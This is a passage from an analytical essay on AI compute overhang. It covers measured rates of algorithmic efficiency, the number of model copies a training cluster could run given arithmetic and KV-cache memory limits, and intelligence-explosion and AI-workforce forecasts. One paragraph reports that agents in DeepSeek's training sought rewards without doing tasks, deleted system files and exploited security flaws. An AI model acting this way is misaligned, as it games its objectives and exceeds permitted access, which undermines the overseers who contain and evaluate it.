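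Some readers of Christiano's post doubted that chess is a good guide to AI in general. One argued that chess has a long and steady record because it never had a breakthrough, whereas in other fields a single paper can cut the computing requirement by many orders of magnitude. Another pointed to Go, where KataGo plays better on one processor core than older programs can on large clusters, even if it runs only one trial per move. That commenter mostly credited hardware that made it practical to train neural networks. If so, comparing old and new Go programs would credit software with a gain that nobody could have used ten years earlier.

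### Other fields, and the problem of selection

Outside chess, many of the best-known figures come from people who were looking for large gains. For example, better algorithms brought a 43,000-fold gain in 15 years on a single production-planning problem, which is about a doubling every year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, traces this example to a talk by the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel and thinks it was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups".

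Grace collected evidence from six fields for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of AI. Overall, she found that algorithms had contributed between half as much as hardware and the same amount:

- Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and roughly half of this came from hardware.
- Go programs improved by about one stone a year, a stone being the unit of handicap in Go. Hardware again seemed to account for about half.
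- The largest number that anyone had split into its prime factors grew by 5.5 digits a year, but people also spent about 10,000 times as much computing on the later records as on those of 1990.
- In competitions for logic problems known as SAT, which ask whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions, programs improved by only 5–15% a year.

The SAT figures depend heavily on how the test problems were chosen. Surveys that used problems chosen afterwards found much faster progress than the competitions, whose organisers had chosen the problems in advance. Grace therefore advises treating many of the estimates as optimistic. AI Impacts also notes that nobody has updated her findings for the rapid progress in machine learning since 2013.

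Two later studies tried to avoid cherry-picking. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran 20-year-old programs on new computers and new programs on 20-year-old computers. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so software had contributed at least as much as hardware. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace how families of algorithms had developed. Many families had hardly improved. For problems with a million items, 30% to 43% of families had improved faster than hardware, and better algorithms tended to help more on larger problems.

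A speed-up factor can also leave out the most important gains. The survey in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) includes a study of mixed-integer programming, a kind of planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Better algorithms made the solvers 50 times as fast between about 2001 and 2020. But the study also found that in one benchmark, 62% of the problems had once taken more than 24 hours to solve and now took 104 seconds on average.

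### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained about a dozen image-recognition networks designed after AlexNet (2012) and calculated how many FLOP each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over those seven years.

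The best design, EfficientNet, needed half as many FLOP for each pass through the training images and 22 times fewer passes. The second number depends on when AlexNet's makers stopped training. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if they had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold. The result also depends on details of the training procedure. One change to how fast the networks adjusted their parameters often made the newer designs look two to four times as efficient.

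Hernandez and Brown considered their 44-fold figure an underestimate of progress, because they measure gains only after a task has first been solved. AlexNet was an enormous advance on its predecessors, but it counts as a gain of one because it is the starting point. They argue that DQN, an older game-playing network, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much computing as AlphaGo to play Go at the same level. Nobody runs such experiments, so the savings from first solving a problem rarely appear in the data.

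"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports that the computing needed to run a trained network fell at rates similar to those for training, though this finding rests on fewer examples. The computing needed to classify an image at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months.

### How to measure savings in language models

Language models have no fixed finish line like AlexNet's accuracy that developers have kept training towards for a decade. Ho and his co-authors instead fitted a formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. Its starting point is a scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

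*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms work as if they multiplied *N* and *D* by a fixed factor every year. If a 2022 model predicts text as well as a 2020 model with four times as many parameters and the same data, the 2022 model's effective size is four times its real size.

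Since training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, the two gains multiply. If effective size and effective data each doubled every 17 months, the training compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8.5 months. Ho and his co-authors estimated that it halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14. A halving time of *T* months converts into a yearly factor as follows:

yearly saving = 2<sup>12/*T*</sup>.

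Eight months gives 2.8, which people usually round to three, and the range runs from 1.8 to 5.3.

The computing needed to run a model depends on its number of parameters, *N*, but not on the amount of data used to train it, *D*, so a reduction in training computing does not necessarily reduce running computing by the same factor. If the computing needed for training falls threefold in a year, with smaller models and less data each contributing a factor of √3, the number of FLOP per token falls only by √3, or about 1.7-fold. Developers can reduce it further by training a small model for longer than would minimise the computing used in training, so the two rates need not stay in that proportion.

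### Three, six or sixty times a year?

Ho's 2024 estimate covers only pre-training and text prediction, so it leaves out the post-training that has produced most of the recent gains in mathematics and programming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and others, combines many benchmarks to put models on one scale of ability. It estimates that better software reduces the computing needed to reach a given ability about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty.

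MIRI's Technical Governance Team found much higher figures in a December 2025 analysis. For each level of ability, it measured how quickly new models reduced the least training compute any model had used to reach that level. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. The team calls this "catch-up" progress because it measures how much less compute developers need to repeat what somebody has already done.

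The differences between these rates become enormous after a few years. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in March 2023, worth $44 million at $3 per H100-hour. If a saving of *g* per year had continued for three and a half years, a model as good as GPT-4 would have needed 1/*g*<sup>3.5</sup> as much by September 2026:

| Saving per year | Total saving | Training FLOP | Cost at $3 an hour |
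|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 47-fold | 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $940,000 |
| 6-fold | 530-fold | 4.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $83,000 |
| 16-fold | 16,000-fold | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | $2,700 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 million-fold | 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | $26 |

The last row is not credible, so a rate of 60 can describe at most a short period just after a new ability appears.

Two models released in December 2024 suggest how quickly better software has reduced the computing needed to match the original GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 was better than GPT-4 at most tasks and took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, 6.4 times less than GPT-4 had taken 21 months earlier. That is a 2.9-fold reduction a year, and the true rate is higher because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens, came close to GPT-4 on several benchmarks with 25 times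 less computing, a reduction of about 6.3-fold a year. But Microsoft trained it largely on text that other models, including GPT-4, had written, so part of the saving was possible only because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.

The catch-up rate matters to an overhang mainly because it affects how soon other developers could build their own version of the first advanced AI. It does not measure how much computing the first one will need. A forecaster who applies a rate of 16 or 60 to a system that nobody has built would probably underestimate the computing it needs by a wide margin.

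### Do the gains depend on scale?

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing on a small run as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model, trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold total saving that Ho's 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

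Most of the software changes, such as newer ways to encode the position of a word, saved less than half of the computing. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes together saved only 7.9-fold, because some of them solve the same problem. After adding everything else they found in the literature, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold saving at small scale.

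In larger experiments, the computing saved by switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with the level of performance required. Until 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token after another. Nearly all present language models are transformers, which relate all the tokens in a passage to each other at once. Gundlach and his co-authors trained both kinds at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continued, the factor would be about 77 for the largest training runs of 2017.

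A second change, from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling, also became more valuable with scale. Under Kaplan scaling, developers spent most of any extra computing on more parameters. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which is the Chinchilla rule. The two rules give much the same result for small training runs, but the Kaplan rule wastes computing on large ones.

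Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the switch from LSTMs to transformers had cut the computing needed 352-fold, and the new scaling rule another 3.7-fold. Together that is about 1,300-fold of the 3,360-fold total they can explain, or 88% of the gain when counted in doublings. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew at least fourfold between 2017 and 2023 because developers trained larger models, without any new invention. A study that records the best model of each year would count this growth as algorithmic progress.

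The main weakness is how far Gundlach and his co-authors extrapolate. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. LSTMs were also no longer popular by the time of the large training runs, so nobody knows how well a carefully tuned one would have done. Even with the extrapolation, they account for a 3,360-fold gain, while Ho's estimate is 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Ho's estimate might be too high. Gundlach and his co-authors cite an analysis by Parker Whitfill, who argues that correcting for a statistical bias could lower it about tenfold.

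If they are broadly right, better software helps owners of large clusters far more than owners of old desktop computers. That counts against the idea that a few insights would let someone train an advanced AI on modest hardware. It does not rule the idea out, because an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person might be nothing like a transformer.

### The cost of a fixed capability

In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019, in about three hours on eight H100s, for $73. He put OpenAI's original cost at about $43,000. The cost fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved by 30–40% a year over most of that time, so better software and everything else cut the cost by only 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year. GPT-2 is very small by present standards, and Gundlach's results predict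 slower progress for such models than for the average of all models, though one example can't confirm them.

The price of *running* a model of a given ability has fallen faster. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a particular benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, though the fastest falls had been brief. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a later paper by Gundlach and other MIT researchers, estimates that the price usually falls five- to tenfold a year.

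Prices can also fall because hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. To remove these effects, the MIT researchers looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since many companies compete on price to offer them, and then divided the fall in price by the improvement in hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms. That is close to Ho's 2024 figure for training, but the match may be a coincidence, since the two studies measure different quantities over different periods.

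Prices per token can also mislead, because reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. The price per completed task is a better guide. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% for $11.64 each, nearly 400 times less. The fall was exceptionally large because o3 had been run in a setting that made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which left an unusual amount of waste to remove.

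Rising chip rents in 2026 have slowed the fall in the cost of AI tasks but haven't stopped it. If better algorithms cut the computing a task needs to a third in a year while the rent for the same chip rises by half, the task still costs half as much as before.

### Has hardware outpaced software?

Many versions of the overhang argument assume that hardware improves quickly while software lags behind. The table compares the measured savings from algorithms with hardware gains over roughly the same years, both as factors per year. The hardware gains are in computing per dollar for language models and in speed for everything else.

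| Task | Period | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning problem | 1988–2003 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mixed-integer programming | about 2001–2020 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2021 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Language models (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.3–1.4 |

Software improved at least as fast as hardware in every row of the table, and much faster for language models. Selection bias explains some of this, since researchers measure progress where there has been some, but the bias would have to be very large to reverse the result for language models. Even the bottom of Ho's range, a 1.8-fold yearly reduction in the computing needed, exceeds the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar.

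Total training compute has still grown faster than software has improved, increasing four to five times a year, because developers spent so much more. In Ho's analysis, larger models and data sets also account for more of the improvement in language models than better algorithms do. The premise that hardware has advanced faster than software therefore holds for the amount of hardware in use but not for its price-performance.

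These rates bear less on Sandberg's argument than they seem to. He was concerned with how long people might have to wait for software that works at all, but every row in the table begins with software that already worked. Efficiency could improve rapidly for decades while the decisive idea was still missing, and those gains might or might not carry over to a system built on that idea.

Better software also changes the date *H* at which hardware becomes sufficient. Home computers were fast enough for champion-level chess years before anyone had a program that could play that well on them, so an overhang may be visible only after the software exists.

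### Could AI researchers find large savings on fixed hardware?

An overhang would let a developer run many copies of an AI that can do AI research. If these copies found better algorithms, the same chips could run more copies, or better ones, which could look for further improvements. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles, a number economists often call *r*.

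Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the efficiency of their software. Each further doubling of efficiency then requires 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before, while twice as many researchers are available to do it. The time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and progress slows. A small error in *r* therefore reverses the forecast, and *r* is hard to measure because that requires data on both research effort and results.

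*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, models this loop. The results depend on *r*, on how much the first AI researchers speed up progress, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden had to guess at all three, and gave each a wide range. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would bring more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten. A year of AI progress here means a year's progress at the recent rate, from hardware and software together.

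The usual objection is that the researchers would run out of computing for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing, which the formula for research speed expresses as ρ. They used data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

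Whitfill and Wu obtained opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, all computing for research counts equally, and researchers and computing can replace each other quite well. That would make ρ positive, and no shortage of chips could put a ceiling on progress. In the second, laboratories must test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones, so a fixed stock of chips allows fewer useful experiments as those models grow, and extra researchers can hardly make up for missing computing. With only four companies and about a decade of data, they could not say which version is right.

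Gundlach's experiments support both sides of this choice. The transformer's growing advantage was already visible in models that cost almost nothing to train, so AI researchers could look for similar changes with very small experiments. But the small experiments could not show how far the trend would continue, so a laboratory would have to check that on a large run before relying on the result.

Fixed hardware would also end any gains that came from using the same algorithms on ever larger runs. If those gains made up a good part of the measured threefold saving a year, AI researchers would have to replace them with new ideas to keep up the old rate. But the existing clusters would already be very large, so a new design that beat the transformer as clearly as the transformer beat the LSTM could bring most of its benefit at once.

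## How many copies of a trained system can existing computers run?

In 1998, developers could spend months or years training a speech or text program, but customers received fully trained copies. Moravec expected the same of robots. He imagined factory supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, which could have run 1,000 robots' programs once training was over. For some language models, the computers used for training could run more than a million copies.

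Training takes so much more computing than running a copy because it processes so many tokens. Llama 3 70B, the model in devrandom's estimate, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, each of which took about three times as much computing as a token that the finished model writes. A copy writing 40 tokens per second, several times as fast as people read, would need about 36,000 years to use as much computing as its training did. Developers finish training in days or months by using thousands of chips, which they still have when training ends.

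### From the length of training to a number of copies

Suppose a developer trains a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens in *T* seconds. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so the cluster works at 6*ND*/*T* FLOP/s. Writing one token takes about 2*N* FLOP. If the cluster can keep up the same rate when it runs the finished model, it writes

(6*ND*/*T*) / 2*N* = 3*D*/*T* tokens per second.

For a fixed number of training tokens *D* and training time *T*, the number of copies the training cluster can run does not depend on the model's size. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many chips to train, but each token it writes also takes ten times as much computing. If each copy needs *v* tokens per second, the cluster can run 3*D*/(*Tv*) copies.

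Meta's model card for Llama 3 70B gives a little over 15 trillion tokens and 6.4 million H100-hours. The calculation for a cluster of 24,000 H100s is then:

- 6.4 million chip-hours / 24,000 chips = 267 hours, which is about 11 days or 960,000 seconds.
- 3 × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) / 960,000 = 47 million tokens per second.
- 47 million / 40 = 1.17 million copies.

Meta may not have used all 24,000 chips at once. Meta (2024) described two clusters of that size, but said its most efficient training used 16,000 chips together. On 16,000 chips, the run would have taken 17 days. A 24,000-chip cluster can run the same number of copies however many chips were used in training, because each chip still contributes about 1,950 tokens per second.

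The total of 1.17 million is close to the 1.2 million copies that devrandom calculated in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* from an assumed speed per chip. The agreement is partly luck. The model card's chip-hours imply an average of about 270 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 28% of peak, but Meta reported more than 400 for its best configuration. At 400, the same cluster could run 1.7 million copies.

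The count also depends on how long training takes. A developer that trained the same model over 90 days would need an eighth as many chips and could run about 145,000 copies on them afterwards.

A larger uncertainty is whether human-level AI will need as much training data as Llama did. Devrandom thought it would, and estimated that a person takes in about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits through the senses in 20 years. Llama's training data contained 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. This is weak evidence, since most of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive. Byrnes's estimate suggests it would not. If training an engineer takes only as much computing as 20 years of the engineer's work, a cluster that did the training in 11 days could run just 660 engineers.

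Devrandom's post acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need smaller training clusters and so reduce the overhang. But a smaller training cluster would reduce only the number of copies that cluster could run. Other people's clusters would still exist, and a system that learned so efficiently might be able to run on a great many of them.

### How much memory does each copy need?

Several replies to devrandom's post pointed out that the chips would run out of memory before they ran out of arithmetic capacity. In this calculation a "copy" is a separate stream of work. All the copies on a server can share one set of parameters, but they normally can't share their context, the text that each has read and written so far.

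To avoid repeating old calculations for every new token, a transformer stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token in each layer, called keys and values. Engineers call this store the KV cache, or attention cache. For each token of context it takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where a head is one of several parts of a layer that compare tokens in different ways. *KV-LTM* (2026) works this out for Llama 3.3 70B, a later version with the same dimensions. It has 80 layers, eight key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, with two bytes per number, so each token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte.

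Meta's two clusters have eight chips in each server, according to *Meta's H100 clusters*. A server therefore has 8 × 80 = 640 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and 24,000 chips make 3,000 servers. With one set of parameters in each server, the memory limit follows in a few steps:

- The parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which leaves 500 gigabytes for caches.
- The original Llama 3 accepts at most 8,192 tokens of context. A cache of that length takes up 8,192 × 327,680 bytes, or 2.7 gigabytes.
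- A server has room for 186 such caches, so the cluster can hold about 560,000 copies.
- Later versions accept 131,072 tokens. A cache of that length takes up 43 gigabytes, a server has room for 11.6 on average, and the cluster can hold about 35,000 copies.

Memory and arithmetic allow the same number of copies when each copy has about 3,900 tokens of context, or roughly 3,000 words. Devrandom's 1.2 million copies could therefore hold short conversations. For copies that work on a large program for hours and have to keep much of it in context, 35,000 is the better estimate.

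One reply concerned a much larger system, with 100 trillion parameters. Even if each copy's own data took up only 1% as much memory as the parameters, a million copies would need around ten million GPUs. This is a serious objection to any claim that today's largest clusters could run a million copies of such a system. It is a weaker objection to the ratio between training and running, because training such a system would also take far more chips. Training it on just 15 trillion tokens in 90 days would take about 2.9 million H100s at 40% utilisation, which would have enough memory for roughly 200,000 copies.

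### What changes the number

Some models need far less cache than others. The figures in the table come from *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), *Minima-KV* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The last is a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its model of the same name.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 819 kilobytes | 107 gigabytes |
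| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 kilobytes | 68 gigabytes |
| Llama 3 70B | 328 kilobytes | 43 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 kilobytes | 9.2 gigabytes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66 kilobytes | 8.6 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 kilobytes | 0.12 gigabytes |

A model's number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate the size of its cache. Llama 2 13B needs two and a half times as much cache as Llama 3 70B, because each of its heads has its own keys and values, whereas in Llama 3 70B each group of eight heads shares one set. DeepSeek-V3 reduces its cache by compressing the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one short list, and Qwen3.6-27B does so by keeping a full cache in only 16 of its 64 layers.

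Storing each number in fewer bits also makes room for more copies. With 8 bits instead of 16, Llama 3 70B's parameters take up 70 gigabytes and every cache shrinks by half. The cluster can then hold about 1.3 million copies with 8,192 tokens of context, more than double the earlier figure. *Minima-KV* notes that a server also needs memory for temporary results and for gaps between stored blocks, so these figures are upper limits.

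Copies can share the part of their context that is identical. Suppose every copy on a server needs the same 100,000 tokens of documents and another 8,192 tokens of its own. If each copy stores all its tokens separately, the server has room for 14 copies of the 16-bit model. If they share one cache for the documents, it has room for 174. This matters a lot for an overhang because a developer that puts thousands of copies to work on one project would give them much of the same material.

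While a copy waits for a person to reply or a program to finish, the operator can also move its cache to ordinary memory or a solid-state drive, making room for another copy, and load it again later. DeepSeek keeps most of its cached data on such drives for at least 72 hours. A cluster can therefore keep many more copies in progress than it can run at once. Keeping the cache for everything a copy has ever read would still take a lot of storage. The figures in *KV-LTM*, which proposes saving old caches as a personal assistant's long-term memory, imply about 1.3 terabytes per user per year for a model with eight billion parameters.

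Memory bandwidth limits how fast the copies can write. To write one more token for each copy, the chips must read the shared parameters and every copy's whole cache. Eight H100s can read 26.8 terabytes per second, so reading all 640 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds. A server with full memory can therefore write at most 42 tokens per second for each copy. This is just above the assumed 40, and real servers don't reach their theoretical bandwidth. With 35,000 long-context copies, the cluster would do arithmetic at only about a tenth of the rate it reached in training.

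Another reply estimated this loss from prices. OpenAI then charged about three times as much for each token a model wrote as for each token it read, and Anthropic charged five times as much, which suggested that writing is perhaps three to ten times less efficient. Reading resembles training because the chips process many tokens at once. If writing is that much slower, the 1.17 million copies fall to between 120,000 and 390,000. But prices also depend on the length of customers' contexts and what customers are willing to pay, so this gives only a rough range.

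Reasoning models can also write more tokens for the same task. DeepSeek lets users set its model's reasoning effort on a scale from 1 to 100. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, raising the setting from 25 to 100 improved the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but the model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens. At the higher setting, the same chips would run as many copies, but each would finish about two-fifths as many tasks in a day.

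### A 2026 model on the same chips

Better software can greatly change how many copies a computer can run, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shows. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts. In each layer, a token passes through only six of 384 experts, plus one more that every token uses. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only 16 billion of them to write a token.

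In DeepSeek's own tests, the model did about as well as leading closed models on several programming benchmarks. It solved 74.2% of one set of real software tasks, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It did worse on tasks that require expert scientific knowledge, scoring 31.2% against 51.8% on one benchmark. Copies of it would be much more useful than copies of the original Llama 3, though they wouldn't match the best models at everything.

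The arithmetic limit depends on the 16 billion parameters in use. DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (16 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (45 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before post-training. At the rate implied by Llama 3's model card, 24,000 H100s could do that in 658,000 seconds, or 7.6 days. The formula 3*D*/*T* then gives 205 million tokens per second, enough for 5.1 million copies at 40 tokens per second. Extending the context from 4,000 to a million tokens adds only a quarter to the arithmetic, because the model attends to only a small selection of earlier tokens.

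The memory limit depends on all 552 billion parameters, since the next token may need any of the experts. At 8 bits each, they take 552 gigabytes and leave only 88 gigabytes of a server's memory for caches. (The model also has 196 billion parameters in look-up tables, which can stay in ordinary memory.) But a cache for 131,072 tokens takes only 117 megabytes, so the server has room for about 750 copies and the cluster for about 2.3 million. Fetching all the parameters takes 21 milliseconds, which is just fast enough for 40 tokens per second.

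An operator can run more copies by spreading one set of parameters over several servers. Four servers would have about 2,000 gigabytes left for caches, enough for 4,300 copies per server, and arithmetic would then limit the number of copies more than memory. The chips would have to exchange data between servers for every token, so 5.1 million is an upper limit that a real system would probably not reach.

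The same 24,000 chips could hold about 35,000 copies of a Llama model with long contexts, or 2.3 million copies of a better model from two and a half years later, about 65 times as many. The amount of finished work grows by less than that, because the newer model writes long chains of reasoning.

The gain also depends on the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Even at 4 bits each, its parameters would take up 800 gigabytes, more than the chips in an eight-chip H100 server can hold. A small operator with one such server could run V4.1-Flash for hundreds of users but couldn't run V4-Pro without moving some of its parameters to slower memory.

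### How many AI workers have forecasters predicted?

The next table applies the Llama calculation to two larger stocks of chips: OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the 15.8 million in the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks. The memory figures assume that each H100-equivalent has the 80 gigabytes of an H100, which is only roughly true of newer chips.

| Chips | Arithmetic limit | Memory limit, 8,192 tokens | Memory limit, 131,072 tokens |
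|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 1.17 million copies | 560,000 | 35,000 |
| 1.7 million | 83 million | 40 million | 2.5 million |
| 15.8 million | 770 million | 370 million | 23 million |

Published estimates of AI workforces cover a similarly wide range. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This holds for a system that takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s to run, but 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP is 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. The computing power used to train Llama 3 70B could run 36,000 copies of it for a year, about 9,000 times fewer. If human-level AI arrives after a much smaller training run than Karnofsky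 assumed, its developer will start with far fewer copies.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes fewer but much faster workers. In March 2027, its fictional leading company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. By September, it runs 300,000 copies of a better system at about 50 times human speed. In the compute forecast that Romeo Dean wrote for the scenario, a leading company could run about a million such copies by the end of 2027 using a small part of its hardware.

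These speeds matter as much as the number of copies. One reply to devrandom put human thought at about nine tokens per second. A copy running fifty times faster would generate 450 tokens per second and use as much arithmetic as 11 copies at 40 tokens per second. At Llama 3 70B's computation per token, 300,000 of these fast copies would need about 70,000 H100s, and a model that used a trillion parameters for each token would need about a million. OpenAI already had more than a million in 2025, so there is enough total computing for the scenario. It is doubtful because ordinary GPUs can't generate 450 tokens per second for one user with a large model, though devrandom noted that specialised chips from Groq reached 300 with a 70-billion-parameter model.

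Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) compared the number of tokens OpenAI's chips could produce with the number GPT-5 would need to do a human worker's tasks. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy millions of digital workers, but the uncertainty was very wide, and the estimate applied only to the narrow range of tasks that GPT-5 could do.

The number of tokens needed per task makes such estimates very uncertain. A person thinking at nine tokens per second gets through about 260,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A cluster that writes 47 million tokens per second produces four trillion a day, the equivalent of 16 million human working days. If the model needs ten times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the equivalent falls to 1.6 million. Both figures assume that the model can do the work at all.

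### Do more copies get more work done?

Very large numbers of agents already run at the same time in practice when their tasks are separate. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It usually needs a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. DeepSeek needed millions of sandboxes at the same time to train V4.1-Flash. One ordinary server could support more than 2,500 of them, so the sandboxes for 1.2 million agents would take fewer than 500 servers, a small addition to the 3,000 GPU servers.

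Running so many agents caused problems during the same training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents frequently crashed their environments or looked for ways to get a reward without doing the task. Some deleted important system files, and others exploited newly published security flaws. DeepSeek had to restrict what each sandbox could reach on the network and divide its machines into groups so that one failure wouldn't affect unrelated work.

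Operators can also give many copies the same task and keep the best result. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested this with an open model on a set of real software problems. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each. When it made 250 attempts at each problem, at least one succeeded for 56% of them, about 3.5 times as many. Picking the best result requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, such as software tests, which many kinds of work don't have.

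Copies that work together on one task have had mixed results. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to work in teams, in which a lead agent creates teammates, assigns them parts of the task and checks the combined result. All of them edit the same files and can send one another messages. The company compared the best teams with the best single agents under the same time limits:

| Benchmark and time limit | Single agent | Team |
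|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, 1 hour | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| ProgramBench, 8 hours | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| FrontierSWE v2, 1 hour | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| FrontierSWE v2, 20 hours | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The teams did better at every time limit, but a team can use several times as many tokens as a single agent in the same period, so the results don't show that teamwork uses chips efficiently. DeepSeek also calls the results preliminary. They are still relevant to an overhang, in which chips would be plentiful and a developer might care more about finishing early than about cost.

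Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends on the task. Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). A team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Every team structure did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the one before.

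In January 2026, the software company Cursor described a similar problem it had met when running hundreds of agents on single programming projects. At first the agents had equal status and used a shared file to claim tasks. Twenty agents produced only as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. Cursor got much better results by dividing the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which only carried them out.

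Commenters on devrandom's post also disagreed about whether identical copies would work well together. One argued that the copies may all have the same blind spots. But a developer can train a central model on difficult cases that any copy has met and send the updated parameters to all of them within hours. Human organisations can't spread skills nearly as quickly. This advantage shrinks if the developer trains different copies for different specialities, since an update for one group may not work for another.

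Devrandom's post also raises the possibility that teams of weaker models might reach human-level performance before any single model does, which would lower the count. If each human-level worker were a team of 100 copies, the cluster that could run 1.17 million copies would run only 11,700 workers. The first of these workers would also arrive earlier than a single human-level model, with less of an overhang.

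## Is computing power standing unused, and would a pause build up a reserve?

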